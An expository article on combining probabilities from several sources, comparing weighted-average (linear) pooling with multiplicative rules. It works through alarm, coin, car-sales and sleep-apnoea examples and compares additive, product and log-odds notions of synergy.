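# Linear and multiplicative pooling of probabilistic evidence: why weighted averages cannot represent synergy between independent sources

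## Sources, base rates and two kinds of independence

Probability pooling combines several probabilities for one event into a single probability. Suppose one report puts an event at 81% and another puts it at 54%. The probability given both reports can lie between these numbers, above both or below both, and the two numbers alone don't determine which. A weighted average, however, always lies between them. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) works out a case in which two experts forecast 70% and 80% for an event that had a 50% probability beforehand. If the experts are close to duplicates of each other, with a correlation of 0.95, the model combines their forecasts into 76%. If they are independent, it gives 88%, which is higher than either forecast.

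A source is anything that bears on the event, such as an observed cause, a measurement or a forecaster's report. The single-source probability is the probability of the event given one source alone, averaged over whatever the other sources might show. The joint probability is the probability given everything from both sources, and it is the quantity every pooling rule is meant to estimate. The base rate is the probability before anyone consults any source. A forecaster's stated probability can stand in for a single-source probability only if the forecaster is calibrated. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) defines calibration to mean that events forecast at probability p happen a fraction p of the time in the long run.

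Much of the arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p divided by 1 − p, so a probability of 0.8 becomes 4 and a probability of 0.5 becomes 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio: 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.8 and 0.2 become 1.39 and −1.39 in natural logarithms. Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event occurs, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event does not occur. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

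odds after the evidence = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have, and a test that comes up positive ten times as often in people with the disease as in people without it. The base-rate odds are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies these by 10, giving odds of 10 to 999, or a probability of about 1%. Taking logs turns the multiplication into addition, which is why Neyman measures the strength of evidence in log-odds. Conversely, anyone who knows the base rate and the probability given a single source can convert both to odds and divide the second by the first to get that source's likelihood ratio.

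### The alarm

A Bayesian network represents how several uncertain quantities depend on one another. Each quantity is a node. Arrows between nodes usually run from cause to effect, and following them never leads back to the same node. Each node has a table of its conditional probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any assignment of values to all the nodes. The standard example, in Pearl's *Bayesian Networks* (2011), has arrows from the season to both rain and a sprinkler, from those two to a wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to a slippery one. No arrow joins the season to slipperiness, because the season affects it only through the nodes in between.

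The alarm network has three nodes, with arrows from burglary and from riot to the alarm. Dagum and Galper (2013) present it in *Additive Belief-Network Models*, having adapted it from an example of Pearl's. In Pearl's version, quoted in *Unifying Computing and Cognition*, the competing causes are a burglary and an earthquake. Dagum and Galper give no numbers for their alarm, so the numbers below are illustrative. A burglary and a riot each have probability 0.1, and neither makes the other more or less likely.

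| Case | Probability of the case | Probability that the alarm rings | Case and alarm together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and riot | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Burglary only | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.072 |
| Riot only | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to the base rate, 0.126. For the single-source probabilities, take someone who has learned of a burglary and has heard nothing about a riot. That person has to allow for both possibilities, and so does someone who knows only of a riot:

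P(alarm | burglary) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81

P(alarm | riot) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54

"Burglary" and "burglary only" are different states of knowledge. The figure of 0.8 belongs to someone who knows that there is no riot, and 0.81 to someone who does not know either way. (That the case with neither cause also has probability 0.81 is a coincidence.)

These are the 81% and 54% from the opening question, and the top row of the table gives the answer, 0.9. This is higher than both sources' probabilities, so no weighted average of the two can produce it. Dagum and Galper also conclude, without using numbers, that when the two causes are independent, learning of both should raise belief in the alarm beyond what either supports alone. The prior odds of the alarm are 0.144. News of a burglary alone raises them to 4.26, a likelihood ratio of about 30, and news of a riot alone raises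 them to 1.17, a ratio of about 8.

### The coin

In the alarm example the sources cause the event, but often sources are effects of it. For example, a coin's probability of landing heads is either 2/3 or 1/3, and the two are equally likely beforehand. The event is that the coin favours heads, so its base rate is 1/2 and its odds are 1. A head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so one head has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of the event to 2/3.

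Now suppose two people each report 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, so the odds are 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 and the joint probability is 4/5. If they watched the same flip, the coin has landed heads only once, and the joint probability is still 2/3. Neyman uses this coin to make the same contrast. Satopää and colleagues get the same two answers from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed one, where heads is again twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. They conclude that neither 2/3 nor 4/5 is the better aggregate without an assumption about how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The reports are identical in both cases, so collecting them more carefully would not settle which aggregate is better.

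Asking experts a different question might help. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who must estimate a sum of independent signals. Each expert sees one private signal and one shared by the whole group. In the worst case, no way of combining their estimates guarantees more than a vanishing improvement over ignoring them. But if one expert also predicts another's estimate, that prediction equals the shared signal, and the sum can then be calculated exactly.

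The same device works on the coin. We can ask the first person, who saw a head, what report to expect from the second. If both watched the same flip, the second person is certain to report 2/3. If they watched different flips, the second person had a 5/9 chance of seeing a head, and the expected report is 5/9 × 2/3 + 4/9 × 1/3 = 14/27, or about 0.52. This works only if the first person knows whether they both watched the same flip.

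### Independent, and conditionally independent

Two sources are independent if what one shows does not change the probability of what the other shows. They are conditionally independent if the same holds once we know whether the event occurred. The sources in the alarm example are independent but not conditionally independent, while those in the coin example are conditionally independent but not independent.

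Burglary and riot are independent by construction, but they become dependent once we know that the alarm has rung. Of the 0.126 in the last column of the table, 0.081 involves a burglary, so P(burglary | alarm) = 0.081 / 0.126 = 0.64. If we then learn that there is a riot, only two rows remain, worth 0.009 and 0.045, and the probability of a burglary falls to 0.009 / 0.054 = 0.17, because the riot is enough to account for the alarm. Pearl and others call this pattern explaining away. If the alarm stays silent, the probability of a burglary is about 0.02 whether or not there is a riot. This happens because the table is a noisy-OR, and it does not hold in general.

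Pearl and Russell (2010) give a simple example in *Bayesian Networks*. Two people each toss a fair coin, and a bell rings if either coin lands heads. Given that the bell rang, the probability that the first coin is heads is 2/3. If we also learn that the second coin is heads, the probability drops back to 1/2. Statisticians call this effect selection bias. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* illustrates it with a college that admits anyone who is brainy or sporty. Even if the two traits are unrelated in the population, they are negatively correlated among the students.

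Explaining away can also pass along a chain of causes. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, describe a man who starts sneezing in a stranger's house. He may have a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat. On their numbers, the sneezing raises the probability of a cold from 0.08 to 0.52. Small paw-prints on the furniture suggest a cat, which lowers the probability of a cold to about 0.27 on the same numbers. Then a dog barks next door. A dog would also explain the paw-prints, so a cat becomes less likely and the probability of a cold rises to 0.44. When the researchers gave people this puzzle, most got the direction of every change right without calculating anything.

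The pattern is common but not universal, and Henrion and Druzdzel prove when it holds. Take two independent causes of an effect that someone has observed. Learning of one cause lowers the probability of the other exactly when

P(effect | both) × P(effect | neither) < P(effect | first only) × P(effect | second only)

For the alarm, the two products are 0.9 × 0 = 0 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the inequality holds. The inequality can also go the other way. Combustion needs both flammable material and an ignition source, so for someone who has seen smoke, finding the flammable material can make an ignition source more likely.

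In the coin example, the arrows run the other way, from one cause, the kind of coin, to two effects, the flips. One flip gives information about the other only while the kind of coin is unknown. The first flip has probability 1/2 of landing heads. If it does, the coin is more likely to favour heads, and the probability of heads on the second flip rises to 5/9. Two heads in a row therefore have probability 5/18, slightly more than the 1/4 that independence would require. *Structure Learning and Parameter Estimation for Graphical Models via Penalized Maximum Likelihood* (2023) states the general rule that observing the middle node removes the dependence between the outer nodes if it is their common cause, and creates dependence if it is their common effect.

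Evidence from separate instruments is not necessarily conditionally independent. Neyman imagines a second test for the disease that is more likely to give a false positive when the first test has given one. A patient who tested positive on both and multiplied the two likelihood ratios would be too confident of being ill.

For a yes/no event, two informative sources cannot have both properties at once. Suppose two sources, each of which comes up positive or negative, are conditionally independent. Let p be the base rate. Let d₁ be the difference between the first source's chance of a positive when the event occurs and its chance when the event does not occur, and let d₂ be the same difference for the second source. Then

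P(both positive) − P(first positive) × P(second positive) = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

Unless the event is certain or impossible, the right-hand side is zero only if one of the differences is zero, in which case that source carries no information about the event. For the coin, the right-hand side is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36, the gap between 5/18 and 1/4. Two useful sources that are conditionally independent therefore cannot also be unconditionally independent. The word "independent" alone does not specify which assumption a model makes.

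Research on combining forecasts has tended to assume conditional independence. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) studies two experts whose signals are independent given the true state, an assumption it describes as prevalent in economics, and *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) also focuses on this case. The assumption is appealing partly because, together with the base rate, it determines the joint probability, since the likelihood ratios multiply as they did for two heads. However, Satopää and colleagues cite earlier work by Hong and Page that found the assumption unrealistic for people who reach different forecasts by interpreting the facts differently.

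Plain independence determines much less about the correct joint probability. Satopää and colleagues show this with four equally likely cases and two forecasters, each of whom learns one independent fact about which case holds. Raising the event's probability in two of the cases and lowering it by the same amount in the other two changes the correct probability given both facts, but doesn't change either forecaster's reports or how often each pair of reports occurs.

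The same change is possible in the alarm example. If the alarm is certain to ring when there are both a burglary and a riot, and rings with probability 0.789 for a burglary only, 0.489 for a riot only and 0.001 for neither, the single-source probabilities are still 0.81 and 0.54 and the base rate is still 0.126, to rounding, but the joint probability rises from 0.9 to 1. With two independent causes of probability 0.1 each and those three figures fixed, the joint probability cannot be below 0.9, because the alarm would then need a negative probability of ringing when there is neither a burglary nor a riot.

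## The weighted average of single-source probabilities

The simplest way to combine single-source probabilities is to average them. For an event Y and sources X₁ to Xₚ, the formula is

P(Y | X₁, …, Xₚ) = α₁ P(Y | X₁) + … + αₚ P(Y | Xₚ)

The weights α₁ to αₚ are zero or positive and sum to one. Statisticians call this rule the linear pool.

To apply it to every case of the alarm, we also need the probability of ringing given no burglary, which is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and given no riot, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Equal weights then give these results:

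| Case | Equal-weight average | True probability of ringing |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary and riot | 0.675 | 0.9 |
| Burglary only | 0.445 | 0.8 |
| Riot only | 0.295 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.065 | 0 |

Each average is closer to the base rate of 0.126 than the true probability is. If we multiply each of the four averages by the probability of its case and add the results, we get the base rate again. This happens with any weights, because each source's probabilities average out to the base rate.

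The formula can also be read literally, as a mixture in which a lottery picks source i with probability αᵢ on each occasion, and that source alone sets the chance of the event. With equal weights, a coin toss decides whether the alarm responds to burglaries or to riots, so the two causes never act together. If it responds to burglaries, it rings with probability 0.81 when there is one and 0.05 when there is not, whether or not there is a riot. This alarm would ring in only 47% of burglaries, rather than 81%, because half the time it would be responding to riots instead.

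Statisticians use the same construction to predict sequences. A Markov chain of order k gives the probability of the next item from the last k items, which requires a very large table. A mixture transition distribution model replaces that table with a weighted average of predictions, each based on one earlier item. *Sparse Markov Models for High-dimensional Inference* (2022) describes the lottery: choose how far back to look, then draw the next symbol using only the symbol at that position. The lottery can also pick "position zero", which means the draw ignores the past. *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (2025) uses such a model to predict the next musical note. With m possible notes, a full second-order chain has up to m²(m − 1) parameters, and the mixture has m(m − 1) plus two weights. For twelve notes, that is up to 1,584 parameters for the full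 chain and 134 for the mixture.

The saving limits what the model can represent. *Estimation and selection for high-order Markov chains with Bayesian mixture transition distribution* (2019) points out that the original model cannot capture non-additive effects of several earlier items, such as a pair of notes that together make a third far more likely than either does alone. The form is still used, and *hdMTD* (2025) describes an R package for it.

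### Pooling experts' opinions

The linear pool is best known as a way to combine the opinions of experts. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. Stone considered a group that must make a joint decision and whose members agree on what they want but not on the probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, give the example of three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The plain average is 50%. If the third works on something other than polio and gets a weight of 1/5, while the others get 2/5 each, the weighted average is 46%.

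In DeGroot's 1974 model, each member of a group repeatedly replaces their own probability with a weighted average of everyone's until the group agrees. Suppose one person starts at 0.81 and keeps a weight of 0.8 on their own view, while another starts at 0.54 and keeps a weight of 0.6. After one round they are at 0.756 and 0.648, and they eventually converge to 0.72. Repeated averaging can never take either of them above 0.81, the higher starting probability.

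That follows because the pooled probability always lies between the lowest and highest inputs. The pool also preserves unanimity, meaning that if all the sources give the same probability, the pooled probability is the same. The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the sources give that event, so a panel can pool its probabilities one event at a time.

This last property means that merging outcomes before or after pooling makes no difference. If A and B cannot both happen, then

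α₁[P₁(A) + P₁(B)] + α₂[P₂(A) + P₂(B)] = [α₁P₁(A) + α₂P₂(A)] + [α₁P₁(B) + α₂P₂(B)]

For example, one forecaster gives rain 0.2 and snow 0.3, and another gives rain 0.4 and snow 0.1. Equal weights give 0.3 for rain and 0.2 for snow, so 0.5 for either. If the forecasters had reported only "rain or snow", both would have given 0.5, and the average would also be 0.5. Many other rules fail this test. One such rule takes the square root of the product of the two forecasters' probabilities for each of rain, snow and dry weather, then rescales the results to sum to one. It gives 0.48 for "rain or snow" if we combine rain and snow after pooling, and 0.5 if we combine them before.

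Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved a converse. When there are at least three possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that treats each event separately in this way and also preserves unanimity. The weights must then be the same for every event. Dietrich and List note that it would be natural to give experts more weight in their own field, but the pooled probabilities may then not sum to 1. In the weather example, suppose we trust only the first forecaster on rain, only the second on snow, and both equally on dry weather. The pooled probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, which sum to 0.8.

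Not everyone accepts the two conditions. Dietrich and List conclude that one can defend linear pooling as a fair procedure, but not as a way of making good use of the evidence behind people's opinions. In the coin example, two people who watched different flips both report 2/3, so a rule that preserves unanimity has to give 2/3, even though the joint probability is 4/5.

The linear pool can also create dependence between events that every source considers independent. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 0.9, another gives each of them 0.1, and both consider the events independent. With equal weights, the pooled probability of each event is 0.5, but the pooled probability of both is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, rather than the 0.25 that independence would give. Under the mixture reading, this is because if the first event happens, the first expert is probably right, and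 that expert also expects the second event.

### From experts to networks

A second line of work uses the average inside a Bayesian network, where the sources are variables rather than people. *Dynamic Network Models for Forecasting* (Dagum, Galper and Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1992) describes a dynamic network model for forecasting a changing system. The model repeats a network for each time step and adds arrows from earlier steps to later ones, so a variable can have many parents, some from the current step and some from the past. Instead of one large table for all the parents, the model has one table for the current parents and another for the past ones, and takes a weighted average of the two predictions. The weights change over time, which lets the model adapt when something outside it, such as a new trade policy, changes how the system behaves.

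Dagum and Galper generalised this a year later to what they call additive belief-network models. ("Belief network" is another name for a Bayesian network.) The formula becomes

P(Y | X₁, …, Xₚ) = α₁ P(Y | S₁) + … + αₖ P(Y | Sₖ)

Each S is now a set of sources. The sets may overlap, but together they must cover all the sources. Sources within a set can interact in any way, because the set has its own full table. If an alarm had burglary, riot and power cut as causes, one term could cover burglary and riot, and the other could cover power cut alone. The first term could then assign any probability to the alarm when a burglary and a riot occur together. Averaging applies only between the two terms. In the original alarm, with two causes, a term that covered both would be the full table.

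In the same paper, Dagum and Galper use their riot and burglary example to concede that the simple average cannot in general represent the synergy of two independent predictors. For such synergy, they refer to a companion report on multiplying probabilities. They recommend the average when the causes depend on each other, for instance because riots lead to burglaries.

This position is more cautious than the one in the car-sales paper a year earlier, where Dagum and colleagues call current and past variables independent sources of information but still average them. They may have meant "independent" loosely. Past and present values of a slowly changing system are rarely independent in the sense that matters here.

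### The car-sales example

Dagum and colleagues illustrate the method with invented figures for the supply of American cars in Japan, which is either high or low each month. One table predicts supply from the same month's demand and the health of the industry, and the other predicts it from the previous month's price and supply.

| Demand and industry health, this month | P(high supply) | Price and supply, last month | P(high supply) |
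|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 0.55 | High, high | 0.90 |
| High, low | 0.25 | High, low | 0.40 |
| Low, high | 0.60 | Low, high | 0.40 |
| Low, low | 0.55 | Low, low | 0.10 |

The prediction is α times the entry from the current table plus (1 − α) times the entry from the past table. Every month the model re-estimates α by maximum likelihood, setting it to the value that would have made the last two months' supply most probable.

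At first, demand, price and industry health are all high and supply is low. The past table fits this better, so α is 0, and the forecast of high supply for the next month is 0.40. In month 3 demand drops and supply turns high. For the low supply of month 2, the current table had given 0.45 and the past table 0.60. For the high supply of month 3, they had given 0.60 and 0.40. The probability of both observations is therefore

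(0.60 − 0.15α) × (0.40 + 0.20α)

Between 0 and 1, this expression is greatest at α = 1, so the current table gets all the weight. In month 4, the previous month's supply was high, so the past table assigns a probability of 0.90 to what happened, while the current table assigns 0.60. The expression becomes (0.40 + 0.20α) × (0.90 − 0.30α), which peaks at α = 0.5. In month 5, the past table again assigns a higher probability to what happened than the current table does, and α returns to 0.

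To forecast the following month, the model does not yet know that month's demand or industry health, so it averages the current table over their possible values. The result is 0.56. The forecasts then follow directly:

| After month | Weight α on current table | Current table | Past table | Forecast of high supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
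| 4 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The paper contains two inconsistencies. It first defines α as the likelihood that the prediction from past information is correct, but the formula uses α to weight the prediction from current information. The numbers fit the formula. The forecast after month 6 is also wrong. Price has fallen by then and α is still 0, so the past table gives 0.40, but the paper prints 0.90.

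The example shows how the weights change, but it doesn't show that changing them improves the forecasts. If α had stayed at 0, the forecast would have gone from 0.40 to 0.90 immediately after month 3, and supply did stay high. Over the ten forecasts that can be checked against the series, with month 6 corrected, the mean squared error is 0.21 with the changing weight and 0.145 with α fixed at 0. Ten invented data points can't settle whether re-estimation helps in general, but a weight chosen from two months of data will tend to favor whichever table happened to fit the last surprise.

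### The sleep-apnoea study

The first substantial test, in *Forecasting Sleep Apnea with Dynamic Network Models* (Dagum and Galper, 2013), used data from one patient in a Boston sleep laboratory. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing during the night, for up to 45 seconds at a time. The data consisted of 34,000 recordings of heart rate, chest volume, blood oxygen and sleep state, made twice a second. Dagum and Galper used a clustering program to reduce each continuous measurement to seven levels. They then built the network from the first 27,000 time points and forecast the remaining 7,000, up to ten steps (five seconds) ahead.

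In this study α is the weight on the past, the reverse of the car-sales formula. Dagum and Galper tried several ways of updating α and got the best forecasts by minimising the squared errors of earlier forecasts, with recent errors counting more. Each step back in time multiplies an error's importance by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.7, an error from five steps ago counts about a sixth as much as one from the current step.

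The published error figures cover one-step forecasts for 400 time points, or 200 seconds, including one episode of apnoea. Forecasts of heart rate and chest volume had almost no overall bias. The chest-volume forecasts followed the data most closely and caught every turning point. The heart-rate forecasts were too low at peaks and too high at troughs, and they adapted slowly once the patient stopped breathing. The blood-oxygen forecasts were the weakest. They followed the data well until the episode began, then missed how far blood oxygen fell. Dagum and Galper blame the seven levels, which were too coarse in that range.

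That explanation is plausible, though averaging may also have contributed to the smoothing. The expected value of a mixture lies between the expected values of its parts, so when one part predicts a peak and the other does not, the mixture's forecast is below that peak.

The results are encouraging for such a simple rule, but the forecasts extend only half a second ahead, and repeating the last reading might also work well on a slowly changing series such as blood oxygen. Dagum and Galper hoped that forecasting could reduce the harm from apnoea. To do that, a model would have to predict an episode before it starts, and 200 seconds of data with a single episode provide little evidence of whether this one could. *Uncertain Reasoning and Forecasting*, a later work by Dagum, Galper and colleagues, applied the methodology to predicting outcomes for critically ill patients.

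### What a weight means

*Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool* (Genest and McConway, 1990) reviews several interpretations of the weights. Different interpretations lead to different numbers.

The weights are often interpreted as measures of reliability. Dagum and Galper suggest that if news of the riot comes from an established media channel and news of the burglary is third-hand, the burglary should get less weight. But because the weights sum to one, they can express only relative reliability. Two equally worthless reports each get a weight of 1/2, as do two equally excellent ones. If the reports of a burglary and a riot were both pure noise, the right probability of the alarm would be the base rate, 0.126, but the average would still be between 0.54 and 0.81.

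The problem disappears if the average includes the base rate. In *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, Romeijn (2020) studies someone who starts with a probability r, hears a peer's probability q, and moves to wq + (1 − w)r. Under certain assumptions, w equals the probability that the peer votes for a proposition if it is true, minus the probability that the peer does so if it is false. In the coin example, a head can be treated as a vote of 100% for "the coin favours heads". A head has probability 2/3 if the coin does favour heads and 1/3 if it does not, so w is 1/3. Moving a third of the way from 1/2 to 1 gives 2/3, as Bayes' rule does. With a second peer, however, the right weight depends on how the two peers' opinions are related, and Romeijn notes that linear pooling can represent this only to a limited extent.

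A weight can also measure how much a source contributes to the prediction, for example by the share of variance it explains. The variance of a yes/no event is p(1 − p), which for the alarm is 0.126 × 0.874 = 0.110. Knowing whether there is a burglary explains 47% of this variance, and knowing whether there is a riot explains 17%. Scaled to sum to one, these shares give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Finally, a weight can be the probability that a source's table is the right model, in which case it should change as evidence comes in. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They start with equal weights and then learn that Sugar won. Raiffa showed in 1968 that pooling and updating agree only if we multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescale the weights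 to sum to one. If Daniel had said 0.8 and Fang 0.2, their new weights would be 0.8 and 0.2.

Applied to the alarm over many nights, this rule would eventually put nearly all the weight on burglary, because the burglary table predicts better, though neither single-source table is correct. After 100 typical nights, the odds in favour of the burglary table would be about 10,000 to 1. Under the mixture reading, by contrast, the lottery picks a source afresh every night, and each source's weight is how often it is picked. The weight on burglary that best fits a long record of nights is then 0.70.

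| Meaning of the weight | Weight on burglary | Average given burglary and riot |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, with equally reliable reports | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| How often burglary governs the alarm | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Share of explained variance | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Probability that burglary always governs it, after many nights | nearly 1 | 0.81 |

The correct probability is 0.9.

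## What "synergy" means for probabilities

Learning of a burglary alone raises the probability of the alarm to 0.81, learning of a riot alone raises it to 0.54, and learning of both raises it to 0.9. But a riot adds much less to the probability when there is also a burglary than when there isn't. Writers on probability have used "synergy" in connection with both facts, and the alarm has synergy by some definitions and the opposite by others.

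### A joint probability outside the range

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, say that a person responds synergistically to other people's opinions if the person's new probability lies outside the range of everyone's original probabilities. For sources in general, this means the joint probability is higher than every single-source probability or lower than all of them. Here, "synergy" on its own means this, and the other notions have longer names.

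The alarm shows synergy in two of its four cases:

| Case | Knowing only about burglary | Knowing only about riot | Joint probability | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and riot | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.9 | above both |
| Burglary only | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.8 | between |
| Riot only | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.5 | between |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 | below both |

The 0.81 is an average of 0.9 and 0.8, and it is below 0.9 because a riot makes the alarm more likely even when there is a burglary. Similarly, 0.54 is an average of 0.9 and 0.5. So synergy requires only that each cause makes the alarm more likely, even slightly, when the other is present.

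Philosophers reached the same idea by asking how people should respond to disagreement. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen imagines a doctor who is 97% confident in a drug dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague for an independent opinion. The colleague is 96% confident in the same dosage. Averaging the two numbers would make the doctor slightly less confident, even though a second person has reached the same answer. Christensen thinks the doctor should become more confident.

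Easwaran and colleagues agree, and add the case of two spectators who each think it 80% likely that horse A won a race. Suppose the first spectator believes the second is more likely to report 80% if horse A won than if it lost. By Bayes' rule, hearing that report raises the first spectator's probability above 80%. Easwaran and colleagues propose a multiplicative rule called Upco that gives this result.

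The argument requires the supposition about the second spectator to hold given everything the first already knows. If both had the same view of the race and reason the same way, the first could have predicted the second's report, so the report adds nothing. The supposition can also fail if horse A was a 95% favourite before the race, because a spectator who ends up at 80% has presumably seen something that counted against A.

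Eder's *Disagreement in a Group* uses two versions of an example to show that one cannot tell from the probabilities alone whether synergy is reasonable. Anma and Alma put the chance that Peter will come to their birthday party at 0.7 and 0.9. In the first version, both remember Peter promising a year ago to come. They know that he never breaks a promise, so they doubt only their own memories. Each memory supports the other, and Eder thinks a probability above 0.9 is reasonable. In the second version, both heard the promise a few seconds ago and know that Peter sometimes cannot keep his promises. Neither has information the other lacks, so their agreement gives them no reason to go above 0.9.

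### Additive and product synergy

Two more definitions come from work on qualitative probabilistic networks, which record whether one variable makes another more or less likely but leave out the numbers. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, set out both. Additive synergy is the sign of

P(both) + P(neither) − P(first only) − P(second only)

where each P is the probability of the event in that case. For the alarm, this is 0.9 + 0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.4. Rearranging the terms as (0.9 − 0.8) − (0.5 − 0) makes the meaning clearer: a riot raises the probability of the alarm by 0.1 if there is a burglary and by 0.5 if there isn't. The two causes reinforce each other, and the joint probability is above both single-source probabilities, but each cause adds less when the other is present.

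Product synergy replaces the sums with products:

P(both) × P(neither) − P(first only) × P(second only)

For the alarm, this is 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 × 0.5, which is also −0.4.

Negative product synergy is the condition, given earlier, under which independent causes of an observed event explain each other away. The reason is easiest to see in odds. Before anyone hears the alarm, the odds of a burglary are 1 to 9, with or without a riot. When the alarm rings, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio that depends on whether there is a riot:

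with a riot: P(both) / P(riot only) = 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8

without a riot: P(burglary only) / P(neither) = 0.8 / 0, which is infinite

With a riot, the odds of a burglary rise to 0.2, which gives the probability of 0.17 found earlier. Without one, a burglary is certain, because nothing else could have set off the alarm. In general, explaining away happens when the ratio with a riot is smaller than the ratio without one, and cross-multiplying that inequality gives the condition for negative product synergy. If product synergy is positive, learning that one cause is present makes the other more likely. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, show that product synergy determines which of these two patterns occurs, and Druzdzel and Henrion prove the result for variables with any number of values. In their example, a farmer has a very good crop, and learning that the weather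 was excellent makes it less likely that the farmer used an efficient fertiliser.

It is no coincidence that the two measures are equal for the alarm. Agosta (1991), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions, a property of "noisy-or" models*, calculates product synergy for the event and again for its absence, replacing each probability p with 1 − p. Multiplying out the brackets gives

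additive synergy = product synergy of the event − product synergy of its absence

The product synergy of a silent alarm is 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0, so the other two quantities must be equal. This is also why burglary and riot stay independent when the alarm is silent. In Agosta's example, paw prints in a house could come from a Persian cat or a tabby. If there are prints, evidence for one cat counts against the other. If there are none, both cats become less likely, but learning about one gives no information about the other. Agosta also shows that the causes of a yes/no event cannot stay independent both when it happens and when it doesn't, unless one of them has no effect.

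Often the evidence for the event is itself uncertain. A neighbour, for example, might think that the alarm rang. Let λ be the likelihood ratio of the neighbour's report. From a formula that Druzdzel and Henrion derive, the two causes make each other more likely if the following is positive, and less likely if it is negative:

(λ − 1) × (λ × product synergy of the event − product synergy of its absence)

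When λ is very large, the product synergy of the event determines the sign. When λ is slightly above 1, the second bracket is almost the same as additive synergy, by Agosta's relation. These two synergies can have opposite signs. For example, if an event has probability 0.8 with both causes, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.1 with neither, its additive synergy is +0.1 and its product synergy is −0.08. Each cause is then evidence for the other after a weak report, with λ between 1 and 2.25, but evidence against it after a stronger report.

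A third cause that nobody has observed can also reverse the sign. In an example from Druzdzel and Henrion, the probability of the event depends on causes A and B and on a third cause, X:

| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Product synergy of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X present | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.046 |
| X absent | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.040 |
| X unknown, with probability 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.047 |

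Once the event has happened, A is evidence against B for anyone who knows that X is present or knows that it is absent, but evidence for B for anyone who doesn't know which. Additive synergy cannot reverse like this, because its value in the bottom row is the average of its values in the rows above.

Positive product synergy implies positive additive synergy when both causes make the event more likely. Henrion and Druzdzel claim that only one of them has to, but one is not enough. Suppose the event has probability 0.3 with both causes, 0.9 with the first only, 0.1 with the second only and 0.4 with neither, so that the first cause promotes it and the second inhibits it. Product synergy is 0.12 − 0.09 = +0.03, but additive synergy is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3.

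### The choice of scale

Additive and product synergy both test whether two causes together do more than the sum of what each does alone, but they measure the effects on different scales. Additive synergy compares probabilities. Product synergy compares their logarithms, because multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logs. We could also compare log-odds, and the same table can give a different answer on each scale. Take an event with probability 0.5 when neither cause is present, 0.7 with either one and 0.9 with both:

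| Scale | Effect of a cause on its own | Effect when the other is present | Together, the causes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.20 | +0.20 | exactly the sum |
| Log-probability | +0.34 | +0.25 | less than the sum |
| Log-odds | +0.85 | +1.35 | more than the sum |

The disagreement arises because the steps from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.9 add the same amount to the probability, but the second step increases the probability by a smaller proportion and the odds by a larger one. "More than the sum" therefore has little meaning unless the scale is specified.

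The right scale depends on the question. To predict how many more alarms a security firm would hear if riots became common, we need differences in probability. For explaining away, we need log-probabilities. Log-odds suit conditionally independent sources because their likelihood ratios multiply, so their effects add on this scale. In the earlier coin example, either head alone gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin favours heads. Both together give 4/5, so there is synergy even though the log-odds only add.

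In the alarm example, the joint effect is less than the sum of the separate effects on all three scales, but the joint probability is still outside the range of the single-source probabilities. No choice of scale makes the two notions agree in general, because synergy compares the joint probability with the single-source probabilities, which already allow for the possibility that the other cause is present.

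### Information that only the combination contains

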